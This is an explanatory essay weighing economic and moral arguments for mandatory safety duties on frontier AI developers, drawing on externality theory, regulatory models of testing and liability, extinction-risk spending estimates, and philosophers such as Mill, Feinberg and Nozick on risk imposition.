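# When One Developer's Unsafe AI Deployment Endangers Others: The Case For and Against Mandatory Safety Measures

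## How one developer's AI deployment can endanger other people

Mandatory AI safety measures are duties that a state imposes on companies that build or run AI systems and enforces with penalties or orders to stop. Most of the argument over them concerns frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. These models write text and software, produce images and, increasingly, act on a computer with little supervision. A developer decides how much to spend on safety and its customers decide whether to buy, but many of the people a mistake would hurt have no part in either decision. People disagree about whether this exposure entitles the state to overrule the developer, and their arguments draw on economics, moral and political philosophy, and the history of older dangerous industries.

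### Costs that fall on outsiders

An externality is a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people who are not party to it and that the price does not reflect. In *The Economics of Welfare*, the British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou described cases where A sells a service to B and incidentally helps or harms other people, but nobody can make those people pay for the help or make A compensate them for the harm. One of his examples was factory smoke, which inflicted a "heavy uncharged loss on the community" in damaged buildings and plants, extra washing and extra artificial light. The economist Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, later called the smoking factory the standard example.

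Suppose a factory makes a batch of cloth that sells for £100. Wages, cotton and coal cost the owner £80, which is the private cost. The smoke does £30 of damage to the neighbours, so the social cost, the total cost to everybody, is £110. The owner earns £20 on a batch that leaves the town as a whole £10 worse off. A filter costing £15 a batch would stop all the smoke. The owner would then earn £5 and the neighbours would lose nothing, so the town would be £15 better off than without the filter. But an owner who considers only his own profit will not install it, because his profit would fall from £20 to £5. As Pigou pointed out, he and his customers cannot fix this by rewriting their contract, because the people who bear the loss are not parties to it.

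An AI deployment can cost other people money without endangering them. Pigou rejected as a "specious fallacy" the idea that the losses of firms using an old production method should be counted against a new one. Those firms lose when prices fall, but their customers gain as much from the same fall, so society as a whole loses nothing. An illustrator whose clients switch to a cheap image generator suffers a real loss, and there may be good reasons to help her, but her loss is not evidence that the generator is unsafe.

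A third party, or outsider, is someone whom an AI system affects but who is not its developer, customer or user. The distinction matters for incentives as well as fairness. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) observes that people who could be hurt in an accident always have some reason of their own to take care. That reason is absent when only third parties could be hurt.

Often no one can say in advance whom an unsafe AI deployment will harm, because the risk is diffuse, meaning that it is spread thinly over many people. If each of 60 million people has a one-in-a-million chance of being killed, the expected toll is 60 deaths, yet no individual has much reason to take legal action. A one-in-a-million chance that all 60 million die together has the same expected toll, and is closer to what people fear from the most capable AI models.

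Pigou recorded a case of this kind of thinly spread harm. In 1918 investigators for an air pollution board in Manchester compared the cost of the weekly wash in 100 household statements from the city with 100 comparable ones from Harrogate, a clean town. Smoke cost a working-class household in Manchester an extra 7½ old pence a week, about three per cent of a pound. Across a city of three quarters of a million people that came to more than £290,000 a year, leaving out the extra labour. An opinion article in The National in September 2026 applied Pigou's idea to AI and argued that the smoke was local, visible and traceable to a factory, while AI has no such physical boundary. That contrast holds for a single chimney and its neighbours, but it is weaker for Manchester, where the smoke was visible but nobody could tell which factory had dirtied a particular household's washing.

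Protection against a diffuse risk is usually a public good, meaning that nobody can be excluded from it and one person's use leaves no less for others. Pigou borrowed the example of the lighthouse, which guides ships that cannot easily be charged a toll. If a developer makes its model useless to someone planning an epidemic, the whole population becomes a little safer, but the developer has no way to charge people for that protection.

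Free riding is enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem*, the temptation arises when what each member of a group receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than they get back from their own contribution, and one member's choice has little effect on what the rest do. The contribution may be money or restraint, such as polluting less. Sometimes a few members contribute and the others free ride. But if everyone waits for someone else to contribute, the good is never produced, so a free rider problem can exist even when nobody gets a free ride.

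### Deployment inside the company

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by releasing it publicly, giving selected customers access, or running it inside the company with access to outside systems. Internal use counts because the danger to outsiders depends on what a system can reach, and a model with an internet connection and permission to run code can reach other people's machines before it has any customers.

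*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) counts a system as internally deployed, rather than in development, if it is already doing work for the company. The paper describes two differences between a model used inside a company and the version on sale. The internal model often has weaker safeguards, because refusals get in the way of research and companies therefore use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. It can also often do more, which may include reading the company's private code, changing experimental code and starting the training of new models. However, misuse by a stranger is less likely, because the users are employees rather than anonymous members of the public and the company controls the setting. These conditions do much less to prevent harm from a system that goes wrong by itself, and internal use removes the usual sources of warning,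 since there are no customers to complain and no outside researchers or journalists can examine the product.

Frontier developers are also relying more on highly capable models internally, for their own engineering and research, according to *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). The broad meaning of "deploy" is consistent with legal usage, since *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that the word could mean more than public or commercial release in most of the legal texts it examined.

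### Three routes to harm

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from a panel with nominees from more than 30 countries, sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. These correspond to three ways a deployment can affect people outside it: a customer misuses the system, the system does something unintended, or many uses have a combined effect.

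Misuse is the easiest danger to picture. For example, a man pays for an image generator and uses it to turn a colleague's holiday photographs into a sexual picture, though she never bought the product or accepted its terms. Bengio and colleagues report that cases of intimate imagery made without consent, and of AI-assisted scams and blackmail, are well documented, but systematic figures on how common they are remain scarce. People can also misuse AI to attack software. In one competition they cite, an AI agent identified 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real programs. That skill is equally useful for repairing a hospital's network and for breaking into it, and they leave open whether attackers or defenders will gain more. In all these cases, much of the blame belongs to the person who misuses the system, but the developer controls how much skill and effort the misuse requires.

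Unintended action needs no wrongdoer at all. Suppose that a firm lets an AI agent buy its supplies, and the agent places a mistaken order and repeats it forty times before anyone looks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces how such an order travels: it changes the vendor's order book, a rival's revenue and the manufacturer's cash, and if workers' safety depends on the item, it changes the danger they face. None of them agreed to let a machine do the buying. For each party the work writes the expected harm as a product:

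expected harm = probability of failure × exposure × authority to act × propagation

Authority is what the system may do, and propagation is how far an error spreads before someone stops it, as with the forty orders. The externality is the sum of this product over everyone the action reaches. Nobody has reliable numbers to put into the formula, so it serves as a checklist. It shows that a system that rarely makes mistakes can still be dangerous if it has wide permissions and no one is watching. The sum should include the added danger to the workers, which is plainly a cost to society, but not a rival's lost sales, which on Pigou's reasoning are not in themselves such a cost.

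The third route is the combined effect of many uses, none of which does noticeable harm alone. If ten thousand websites publish AI-written health advice that nobody has checked, someone looking up a symptom has to spend time working out which pages to trust, even if she has never used an AI product. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this as pollution of a shared information environment and identifies two costs, that of checking claims before relying on them and that of undoing decisions based on false ones. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for risks that result from widespread deployment across society and the economy, though the European Union's AI Act gives the phrase a different meaning. This route gives the least support to a complaint against a single developer, because withdrawing any one model would leave most of the pollution in place.

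Responsibility is therefore easier to assign for some routes than for others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that a legal rule can hold a party liable for a harm it caused only if someone can trace the harm to that party, which applies to all three routes. For a purchasing agent, this requires a record linking each decision to the action that followed. It is hard to say what such a record would contain for ten thousand websites.

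### Protecting outsiders and protecting users from themselves

An AI system can also harm its users, but compelling a developer to protect them needs a different justification. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill held that society may coerce a person against his will only to prevent harm to others, a rule now known as the harm principle. Mill wrote that the person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant", so others may argue or plead with him but not force him. Overriding someone's will for his own protection is paternalism, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* (2002) gives compulsory seatbelts and anti-drug laws as examples.

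Laws about AI would mostly bind companies, which makes it harder to tell whether a given law is paternalistic. In *Paternalism*, the philosopher Gerald Dworkin distinguished "pure" paternalism, which restricts the same people it protects, from "impure" paternalism, which restricts someone else for their benefit. A ban on making cigarettes is impure because it restricts the manufacturer to protect the smoker. A ban on factory smoke also stops a firm from damaging other people's lungs, but it isn't paternalistic, because the factory's neighbours can't choose to avoid the harm as smokers can.

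Some AI rules would protect users from their own choices, while others would protect outsiders. Bengio and colleagues report that "AI companion" apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show signs of increased loneliness. A rule limiting how long an adult may talk to such an app would be paternalistic, whatever its merits, but a rule against releasing a model that helps strangers build a weapon would not. Mill exempted children from his principle, so a rule protecting them from a companion app is easier to justify. He also thought that making sellers label a poison did not violate liberty, since a buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the thing is poisonous. A duty to warn users is therefore much easier to justify than a duty to restrain them. The case for compelling developers to protect outsiders doesn't depend on either point, because outsiders never chose the risk.

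### What the law can require

A mandate is a safety measure that the law requires and enforces with a penalty or a halt order. A disclosure duty requires the developer to tell the public or a regulator what its model can do and how the company uses it. A testing duty requires the developer to look for specified dangers before deployment or at intervals afterwards. In an audit, an independent examiner checks whether the developer's claims are true and its safeguards work. Incident reporting requires a company to notify an authority of serious failures within a fixed time. Kwon and Casper give the limit as 15 days under California's SB 53 and 72 hours under New York's RAISE Act. A safety standard sets a level of protection that a system has to reach. A licence requirement forbids the activity until a regulator approves it. A halt order stops a current deployment or blocks an imminent one. The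 duties to disclose, test, submit to audit and report incidents mainly produce information and can leave the decision to deploy with the company, whereas a licence requirement takes that decision away from it.

People who argue about mandates often conflate whether an activity endangers others with whether the danger justifies coercion. The first question depends on evidence about what a system can do and whom it can reach. On the second, Mill wrote in the closing chapter of *On Liberty* that only damage to others, or the probability of it, can justify interference, but that it does not always do so. For example, whoever wins a place in a competitive examination harms the candidates who lose, and no one thinks the law should prevent this.

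The remaining question is which safety measure is justified. Mill considered the same question about poisons. He accepted that they endanger people other than the buyer and that the state may take precautions. He approved of labels, and of a register in which the seller records the buyer's name, the quantity and the stated purpose. But he rejected requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, because that would make poisons always expensive and sometimes impossible to get for legitimate uses. A model that can write both useful software and malicious code raises the same difficulty. Someone who has proved that it endangers strangers, and that the state may therefore step in, must still explain why the developer should need a licence if a test might be enough, or a test if a published report might be enough.

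## The economic case: developers do not bear the full cost of their risks

To decide whether to require a report, a test or a licence, economists compare the cost of each precaution with the harm it prevents. They argue that compulsion is needed because a developer, like the factory owner who would not pay for a filter, ignores most of the harm when it falls on other people.

### How much care a developer chooses

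The economics of accidents has a simple model of this. Let x be the amount of care a developer takes, c(x) what that care costs, p(x) the chance of an accident, and H the harm an accident would do to other people, in money. Let s be the share of that harm the developer expects to bear itself, whether through court awards, fines or lost business. A developer that wants to keep its own costs down chooses x to minimise

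c(x) + s × p(x) × H

while the cost to society as a whole is

c(x) + p(x) × H

The developer's best level of spending on safety differs from society's only because of s, the share of the harm that the decision-maker bears. Society does best when spending continues until the last dollar prevents one dollar of expected harm. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm stops when its last dollar still prevents ten dollars of expected harm, because only one of those ten dollars would fall on the developer.

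In a hypothetical example, a model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a $20 billion loss to outsiders, and a $40 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.5 per cent. The safeguard prevents $100 million of expected harm, so society gains $60 million overall. But a developer that expects to bear a tenth of the loss saves only $10 million, so it skips the safeguard. If this safeguard were the only option, the developer would have to expect to bear at least 40 per cent of the loss for it to be worth buying.

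Real developers have more than two options. The table adds two more hypothetical safeguards, one cheaper and one more expensive, and again assumes that the developer bears a tenth of the loss.

| Safety spending | Chance of the loss | Expected harm to others | Total cost to society | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | $200m | $200m | $20m |
| $2m | 0.8% | $160m | $162m | $18m |
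| $40m | 0.5% | $100m | $140m | $50m |
| $160m | 0.25% | $50m | $210m | $165m |

This developer spends $2 million on safety because that lowers its own costs, so a company that spends money on safety may still spend too little. Society does best with the $40 million safeguard, which still leaves a one-in-200 chance of a $20 billion loss. The economic argument therefore supports more care than developers would choose, but not the removal of every risk.

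A developer can also take too little care because it underestimates the danger. Suppose a court would make the developer pay the entire $20 billion, but the developer believes the safeguard would cut the chance of the loss from 0.1 per cent to 0.05 per cent. It then expects the safeguard to save it $10 million, as before, and again skips the safeguard.

### Testing, approval and liability

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, builds a model around this kind of disagreement. One developer sells an AI system to N identical households over two periods, the short run and the long run. Each household that uses the system benefits, but each additional user also harms all households, including those that never bought it. At the start nobody knows how large this harm is, and the developer is at least as optimistic about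 it as everyone else. The developer charges the highest price buyers will pay, so it collects the whole benefit. The parameter χ (chi) measures how much the developer itself suffers from the harm, and is 0 if the developer is immune and 1 if it suffers as much as a single household.

This gives two rules for releasing the system:

the developer releases if: benefit per user ≥ χ × expected harm

society would release if: benefit per user ≥ (N + χ) × expected harm

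Here "expected harm" is what one more user costs one household. Suppose there are 1,000 households, each would pay $100 for the system, and each new user costs every household 20 cents. A developer with χ = 1 weighs $100 against 20 cents and releases the system, even though the $200.20 cost to society exceeds the $100 benefit.

In the first period, a developer can release the system to a limited number of people to see what happens. Guerreiro and colleagues call this beta testing, but unlike a laboratory exercise, it does real harm. A larger trial is more likely to be informative but exposes people to more harm. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the example of Project Glasswing, in which the developer Anthropic announced a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 to learn about the model's risks before releasing it more widely.

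Approval before release is not enough in this model, because a regulator that can only approve or refuse a system at the outset must decide without trial results, and will refuse some systems that a trial would have shown to be worth having. Leaving the trial to the developer doesn't work either, because the developer ignores most of the harm the trial does and so tests on too many people, and after a moderately bad result it keeps selling a system that it would be better for society to withdraw. Under the best policy, when uncertainty is high, the regulator caps the number of users in the first period, then uses the results to approve the system or order its withdrawal. When uncertainty is low, the regulator allows full release at once. If a release could never be reversed, a trial would serve no purpose, and a single decision at the start would be best.

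Liability can also produce the best outcome, but only if the developer must pay for all the harm that occurs and shares society's beliefs about the risk. Its interests then coincide with society's, and it makes the right decisions about testing and release without being told to. An optimistic developer, however, expects to pay too little, and one that believes there is no danger always releases. A cap on liability has a similar effect, because the developer ignores any damage above the cap.

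The regulator might instead charge a tax in advance, equal to the harm it expects. But an optimistic developer needs a higher tax than a pessimistic one, which already holds back a little out of self-interest. The regulator cannot observe what a developer believes, and every developer would have a reason to feign pessimism. A limit on the number of users avoids this problem because it holds back optimists and pessimists alike. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues show that a tax can do equally well if it takes all the revenue of any developer that departs from the permitted number, but such a tax works like a ban enforced by a fine.

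The paper's conclusion has changed between versions. In November 2023, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor testing was sufficient, and that mandatory testing combined with liability came close to the best outcome when tests were cheap. In the September 2024 version, the developer also chooses how far to go beyond existing technology. Testing and approval then fall short, because a developer that knows the regulator will judge the finished product on its merits can build something riskier than society would want. A threat to refuse anything too novel isn't credible, because once the developer has spent the money, refusing a beneficial product only makes society worse off.

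The 2026 version takes the system as given, and in that setting testing and approval are enough. The stronger result therefore covers whether to release an existing system but does not address what developers choose to build. It also assumes that harm rises with the number of users, so a cap on customers would do little about a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

### Waiting while the danger becomes clearer

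Even a technology that is worth adopting today may be worth delaying. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an AI technology that might cause a disaster. In Guerreiro and colleagues' summary of the model, society gradually learns how likely the disaster is, whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Society therefore has a reason to wait. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) also summarises the model and adds that the case for delay depends on the costs being irreversible.

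Suppose a technology will bring $100 billion of benefits, $10 billion of it in the first year. There is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case adopting it at any time does $300 billion of permanent damage. Adopting it now is worth $100 billion minus an expected $30 billion, or $70 billion. If waiting a year would reveal whether the technology is dangerous, society could give up the first $10 billion and adopt it only if it turned out to be safe. The chance of that is 90 per cent, so waiting is worth 90 per cent of $90 billion, or $81 billion, which is $11 billion more than adopting now.

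Now suppose a developer collects all the benefits but bears only a tenth of the damage. Adopting now is worth $97 billion to the developer. If it waited and learned that the technology was dangerous, it would still go ahead, because the remaining $90 billion of benefits would exceed its $30 billion share of the damage. The information is worth nothing to the developer because it would not change the decision, so the developer has no reason to wait.

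Guerreiro and colleagues report that Gans (2024) found faster adoption can be right when people learn about the harms by using the technology and can reverse course. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has similarly argued that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". This argument is more persuasive for a service that a company can switch off than for a model whose weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) anyone can download and keep. It is also weaker when researchers can discover a danger without releasing the model, for example by testing whether it helps people break into computers.

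### How much safety is worth paying for

The models so far compare a developer's choice with society's, but they don't estimate how much should be spent. Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried to calculate this for the most extreme risk, that AI causes human extinction. He has since gone on leave to work at Anthropic. According to Platypus Economics, a newsletter whose author describes Jones as a friend, his work on this subject predates the move.

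He starts with the value that governments place on preventing a death. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to reduce their chance of dying by one in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save, on average, one life. American agencies use figures of about this size when they write safety rules. Platypus Economics cites airbags, which cost the United States an estimated $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. That is $1.2 million per life, so airbags are easily worth their cost.

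If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person, about $85,000. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans lost nearly 4 per cent of GDP by limiting their activity in response to a mortality risk of around 0.3 per cent. He concedes that nobody knows whether 4 per cent was the right amount.

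The full model weighs consumption today against the chance of surviving to enjoy the future. Its main assumptions are:

- The risk of extinction is 1 per cent if nobody spends anything to reduce it, and it arrives once, at the end of ten years.
- Half of that risk is removable by spending.
- Devoting a whole year's GDP to the problem would eliminate half of the removable part.
- The remaining life of an average American is worth about 180 years of consumption.
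- Future generations count for nothing.

With these values, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP each year for a decade on reducing the risk. Jones also ran the model many times with values drawn at random from wide ranges, such as 0 to 2 per cent for the risk and 5 to 20 years for the period. The best level of spending averaged above 8 per cent of GDP, and in most runs it was at least 1 per cent, which for the United States is roughly $290 billion a year.

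Halving the risk to 0.5 per cent lowers the answer from 15.8 to 8.3 per cent, as does halving the value of a life. In a January 2025 draft with the same baseline, Jones changed one assumption at a time, and the answer never fell below 5 per cent.

Spending nothing can also be right, mainly when the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. In his equation, with the other values at baseline, the best amount falls to zero if the risk is below about 0.25 per cent, or if spending a full year's GDP would eliminate less than about 15 per cent of the removable risk.

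Neither of these quantities has been reliably measured. For the risk, Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. His 1 per cent is cautious by comparison, but the survey records opinions about an event that has never happened. For the effectiveness of spending, he tries values from 0 to 99 per cent, nearly the whole possible range. The calculation is most useful as a conditional claim that someone who accepts a 1 per cent risk, and thinks money can substantially reduce it, should want far more than token spending.

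In this model AI arrives whatever anyone does, so slowing it down is not an option. An earlier paper by Jones asks how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth, and its answer depends heavily on how much people gain from being richer. Platypus Economics illustrates this with growth of 10 per cent a year and a 1 per cent annual risk of catastrophe. After 40 years people would be about 45 times richer, but there would be a one-in-three chance that the catastrophe had happened. The gamble is worth taking if every 10 per cent rise in income adds the same amount to well-being, without limit, but it looks terrible if extra wealth eventually stops improving life much. If AI also cures diseases, larger risks become acceptable again, because people would be trading one danger of death against another.

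Even if Jones's figure is right, it applies to society as a whole and doesn't establish who should pay. A government could fund safety research through taxes without imposing any duty on developers. The case for a mandate is stronger when only the developer can apply a safeguard, such as restricting what its own model can access, or when the developer can apply it more cheaply than anyone else.

### Developers would suffer in a catastrophe too

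A disaster that killed everyone would also kill the people who run AI companies, so developers have a reason to be careful even without a law. But they and their shareholders are a tiny part of the population, so they still ignore nearly all of the harm.

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and has 5,000 employees, and each human life is valued at $10 million. If an AI disaster destroyed the company and killed everyone in the United States, the company and its staff would lose $1.05 trillion, including $50 billion for the employees' lives. The lives of all 340 million or so Americans would be worth $3,400 trillion. The company and its staff would therefore bear about 0.03 per cent of the loss, and less if deaths in other countries were counted. Even if ten of its executives each valued their own lives at $10 billion, the share would be below 0.04 per cent.

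Even a small share of the loss can justify a lot of spending. A measure that cut the chance of this catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point would be worth $1.05 billion to the company and its staff. They should therefore be willing to pay $500 million for it, so developers do have an interest in preventing extinction. But they would turn it down at $2 billion, although it would be worth $3.4 trillion to the country. Self-preservation leads developers to buy the cheaper safeguards, but not those that cost more than they are worth to the developer.

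The company collects the revenue from deployment, and its executives may become extremely rich, while almost all of the danger falls on other people. Self-preservation gives developers much less reason to prevent smaller disasters. If an AI system shut down the hospitals of a distant city, the company's employees would probably be unharmed. Their reasons for preventing this would be conscience, the company's reputation and whatever the law made the company pay.

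### Whether a regulator would do better

An externality means that the developer's choice is not the best one, but a regulator's choice may be no better. Guerreiro and colleagues cannot show that it would be better, because they judge every outcome by the regulator's own beliefs. A cap on users helps if the regulator is right about the danger and the developer is too optimistic, but if the regulator is too fearful, it keeps the product from people who would have benefited. They also note that liability works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators do and the two largely agree.

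The regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model has no interests of its own and costs nothing to run. They acknowledge that real regulators can come to serve the companies they oversee, that the harms are hard to measure, and that compliance could hold back innovation. The developer in the model also collects the full benefit of its product. If other people benefit without paying, a developer may deploy too little as well as too carelessly, and a mandate that discourages deployment then also deprives those people of some benefits.

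A regulator can be useful by improving on the level of care the developer would have chosen, even if it doesn't find the best level. In the invented example, a $40 million safeguard against a $20 billion loss pays for itself if it reduces the chance of the loss by at least 0.2 percentage points. If it only reduces the chance from 1 per cent to 0.9 per cent, it prevents $20 million of expected harm, so requiring it leaves society $20 million worse off. To tell these cases apart, the regulator would have to detect a change of a fraction of a percentage point in the chance of something that may never have happened before. The developer faces the same difficulty and has less reason to look for the answer.

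## The moral case: exposing people to danger without their consent

Many people think nobody should put other people's lives at risk without asking them. An economist treats a danger to outsiders as a cost and compares it with the benefits. The moral objection can apply even when the benefits exceed the costs, because the benefits may go to people other than those at risk.

Suppose a developer deploys an AI system that adds one in a million to everyone's chance of dying. This is a small danger for each person. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, so the average person already runs a risk of that size every 70 minutes. But across 8 billion people, the developer should expect its system to kill about 8,000. If the deaths are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 7,700 and 8,300, although nobody can say beforehand who will die.

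### Whether a risk is a harm

Mill applied his harm principle to probable harm as well as actual harm, but he didn't say how probable the harm had to be. Joel Feinberg, the American philosopher who named the harm principle, meant something narrower by "harm" than many of the writers who adopted the phrase, as Jacobson (2000) points out. For Feinberg, harming someone means wrongfully setting back their interests. A baker who wins customers with better bread sets back her rival's interests but does not wrong him, so she does not harm him in this sense.

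It is hard to say whether a risk that never materialises sets back anyone's interests. In the example, more than 7.99 billion people survive the deployment, and a survivor who never hears of the danger seems no worse off than if the developer had done nothing. The law mostly reflects this view. According to *Is risk a harm?*, people generally receive no compensation for blameworthy conduct that does no damage. But most people would pay something to avoid the risk, which suggests they have an interest in avoiding exposure as well as injury.

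The philosopher Joseph Bowen notes that many people think harm helps determine when one person may legitimately exert power over another, so it would be convenient if risk were a harm. But a law can aim to prevent harm without treating risk itself as a harm. Duff and Marshall (2015) describe a "Harm Prevention Principle", on which the state has good reason to criminalise a type of conduct if doing so will prevent harm. A rule that stopped the deployment would prevent 8,000 deaths, whether or not the risk also harmed the survivors.

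In *The Interest in Liberty on the Scales*, Feinberg wrote that few people would deny that there is a reason for a prohibition if it is reasonably necessary to prevent "harm or the unreasonable risk of harm" to others. That reason may not be enough to justify the prohibition. In *Harm to Others* (1984), he explained how to judge whether a risk is unreasonable. The state may step in at a lower probability of harm when the harm would be graver. More risk is acceptable when the conduct is more valuable to the person and to others, so an ambulance driver may drive faster than someone late for lunch.

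The result of applying this test to the AI system depends on whether we consider the danger to one person or to everyone. Each person faces a tiny chance of death, which a modest benefit could outweigh, but thousands of deaths are nearly certain overall, and only a very large benefit could outweigh those. Lawmakers have to consider the total danger because their rule will govern everyone. On Feinberg's approach, they should forbid the system if it only writes advertisements, but they might allow it if it also prevents many deaths.

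The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk can wrong people even if it never injures them, because it takes safe options away from them. If a landowner hides a trap on a footpath, a walker has lost a safe route even if she never steps on the trap. Similarly, if an AI agent can break into the computers of every hospital in a city, patients there no longer have the option of a secure hospital, whether or not anyone attacks theirs. This explains how the 7.99 billion survivors could have a complaint. However, every passing car also makes a street slightly less safe to cross, so there must still be a way to tell which risks are permissible.

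### Forbidding the act or making the developer pay

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974), a libertarian who wanted the state to do very little, pictured a person's rights as a boundary that others may not cross without consent. He asked why the law should ever forbid people to cross that boundary when it could let them cross it and require them to compensate the victim.

Nozick argued that compensating people does not always justify harming them without their consent, partly because of the fear this would cause. A man might consider $2,000 generous compensation for a broken arm and still spend a month afraid if a stranger told him, "I may break your arm in the next month", and promised him $2,000 if it happened. If the stranger threatens several people and attacks one, he might compensate that person, but no one will compensate the others for their fear. Nozick also thought that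 compensation can divide the gains unfairly. If a company would pay up to $500 for permission to do something and the other person would accept $100, they would normally bargain over the $400 difference. A company that acts first and then pays $100 keeps all of it. Money also cannot make up for some injuries, and the person who causes them may be unable to pay.

But it would also be wrong to forbid everything that lacks the victim's consent, because it may be impossible to find the victims in advance. Nozick therefore set out three possible rules for a risky act. The law could:

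- forbid the act and punish it even if no one gets hurt
- permit it on condition that the person who does it compensates anyone it actually injures
- permit it on condition that the person pays everyone exposed to the risk, injured or not.

If a life is valued at $10 million, as in many American safety rules, a one-in-a-million risk of death is worth $10. Paying all 8 billion people for that risk would cost the developer $80 billion. Paying only for the 8,000 resulting deaths, at $10 million each, would cost the same. People who die cannot use the money, but Nozick suggested that people could sell the right to it while they were alive. A company that bought these rights would pay each person at most $10.

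Neither scheme would be easy to run. Sending $10 to everyone alive would be extremely expensive, and compensating only the victims would require someone to show which deaths the system had caused. Nobody would sue over $10. Nozick made the same point about a polluter who costs every American 20 cents, and suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public.

He found no principle for choosing among the three rules. He considered treating a risk as a violation of rights once its expected harm reached a certain level, but he could not see where a believer in natural rights would set that level, since that tradition holds that stealing even a penny violates someone's rights. The expected harm of the AI system is $10 a person, or a thousand stolen pennies. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing someone has the same expected harm as stealing one penny from them.

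### Why a right against every risk would forbid driving

If people had a right not to have their chance of dying increased at all, it would rule out almost everything people do. Sven Ove Hansson's *Risk* (2007), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of driving a car in a town. Every trip slightly endangers the other residents, so a driver would need permission from all of them, and any one of them could refuse. The right would therefore stop bus drivers as well as AI developers. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis.

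Small risks add up, so ignoring every risk below some limit can still leave people in too much danger. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, warns that moral theories with absolute duties can produce paradoxes when applied to probabilities. Suppose the limit is one in 100,000 and twenty developers each deploy a system that adds a risk of one in a million. Each developer is well within the limit, but together they expose everyone to a risk of one in 50,000, which is twice the limit. Banning all twenty systems would be excessive, because the total would be acceptable if only ten went ahead, but someone would have to decide which ten. As Nozick observed, mining and running trains may endanger passers-by as much as forcing them to play Russian roulette with a gun with enough chambers, but mines and railways are far more valuable than the game.

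Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition*, proposes considering whether harm would be a normal result of an action, as well as how probable it is. A car crash usually has a special explanation, such as worn brakes or a distracted driver. A death in Russian roulette doesn't need one, because the gun worked normally. On this approach, deploying a model that gives weapon instructions to anyone who asks is worse than deploying one that would do so only if several safeguards failed, even if the two are equally likely to cause a death. This approach is difficult to apply to AI because the most serious accidents might all involve something abnormal, and it would be strange if that made them less objectionable.

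In *The Limits of a Nonconsequentialist Approach to Torts*, the legal scholar Barbara Fried doubts that a nonconsequentialist approach can avoid adding up costs and benefits. Almost every harmful act is only a risk at the time, since even a gun aimed at someone's head may jam. She argues that cost-benefit analysis is the only standard that works for conduct that is both useful and risky. If she is right, the moral case is not separate from the economic one. Her opponents have to show that how risks and benefits fall on each individual matters in a way that the totals leave out.

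### Fair exchanges of risk

Drivers endanger each other, and most of them would rather accept this than give up driving. Charles Fried, another legal philosopher, suggested that people would agree to a "risk pool", in which each person may impose normal risks on others and accepts similar risks in return. Nozick thought this was workable but not completely fair. A child who is run over has never driven, so she bore the risk from drivers and got nothing in return.

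Hansson develops the idea of exchange into a more demanding test. Each person has a right not to be exposed to danger by others, but this right is overridden if the exposure is part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. The exchange can involve different kinds of risk and benefit. For example, a farmer who never flies may still benefit from the aircraft above his house if they carry his mail. Such a system may also have to remove or compensate for inequalities caused by disease and disability.

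Under this test, the AI system can be permissible despite 8,000 expected deaths if it reduces everyone's risk of dying from disease by more than one in a million, because each person can then regard the exchange as a good one. But if a billion people have no access to the system or to anything it helps to produce, they bear the danger for other people's benefit, and the system fails the test for them however much everyone else gains.

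Much depends on how broadly one defines the system of risk-taking. A very broad definition would allow almost any new danger, because a developer could argue that an outsider who gets nothing from AI still gains from modern technology as a whole, including vaccines and electric light. A stricter version would require that people be better off under the rules for this type of activity than under other feasible rules. For AI, the outsider would have to be better off under rules that allow unsafe deployment than under rules that require a safeguard.

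### Complaints before and after the outcome

Contractualists ask whether people could justify their conduct to each person it affects. The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon held that an action is right if people can justify it to others on grounds that no one could reasonably reject. Contractualists usually compare complaints one person at a time, so a million headaches do not outweigh one death. They disagree about whether to judge a complaint by the risk the person faced beforehand (ex ante) or by what happened to them (ex post).

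In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends the ex ante view. On this view, everyone has the same complaint against the AI system, that it exposes them to a one-in-a-million risk of death. If each person gains something worth more than $10, nobody can reasonably object, even though 8,000 people will die.

The ex ante view differs from cost-benefit analysis when the risks and benefits fall on different people. Suppose the system is worth $5 to each of 7 billion people, while the other billion gain nothing and bear the one-in-a-million risk alone. A cost-benefit analyst would approve, because the total benefit of $35 billion exceeds the expected harm of $10 billion. An ex ante contractualist would object, because each exposed person's expected harm of $10 exceeds each user's $5 benefit. Payment could remove this objection, which is to who bears the risk. If the users paid each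 exposed person $11, or about $1.57 per user, everyone would expect to gain.

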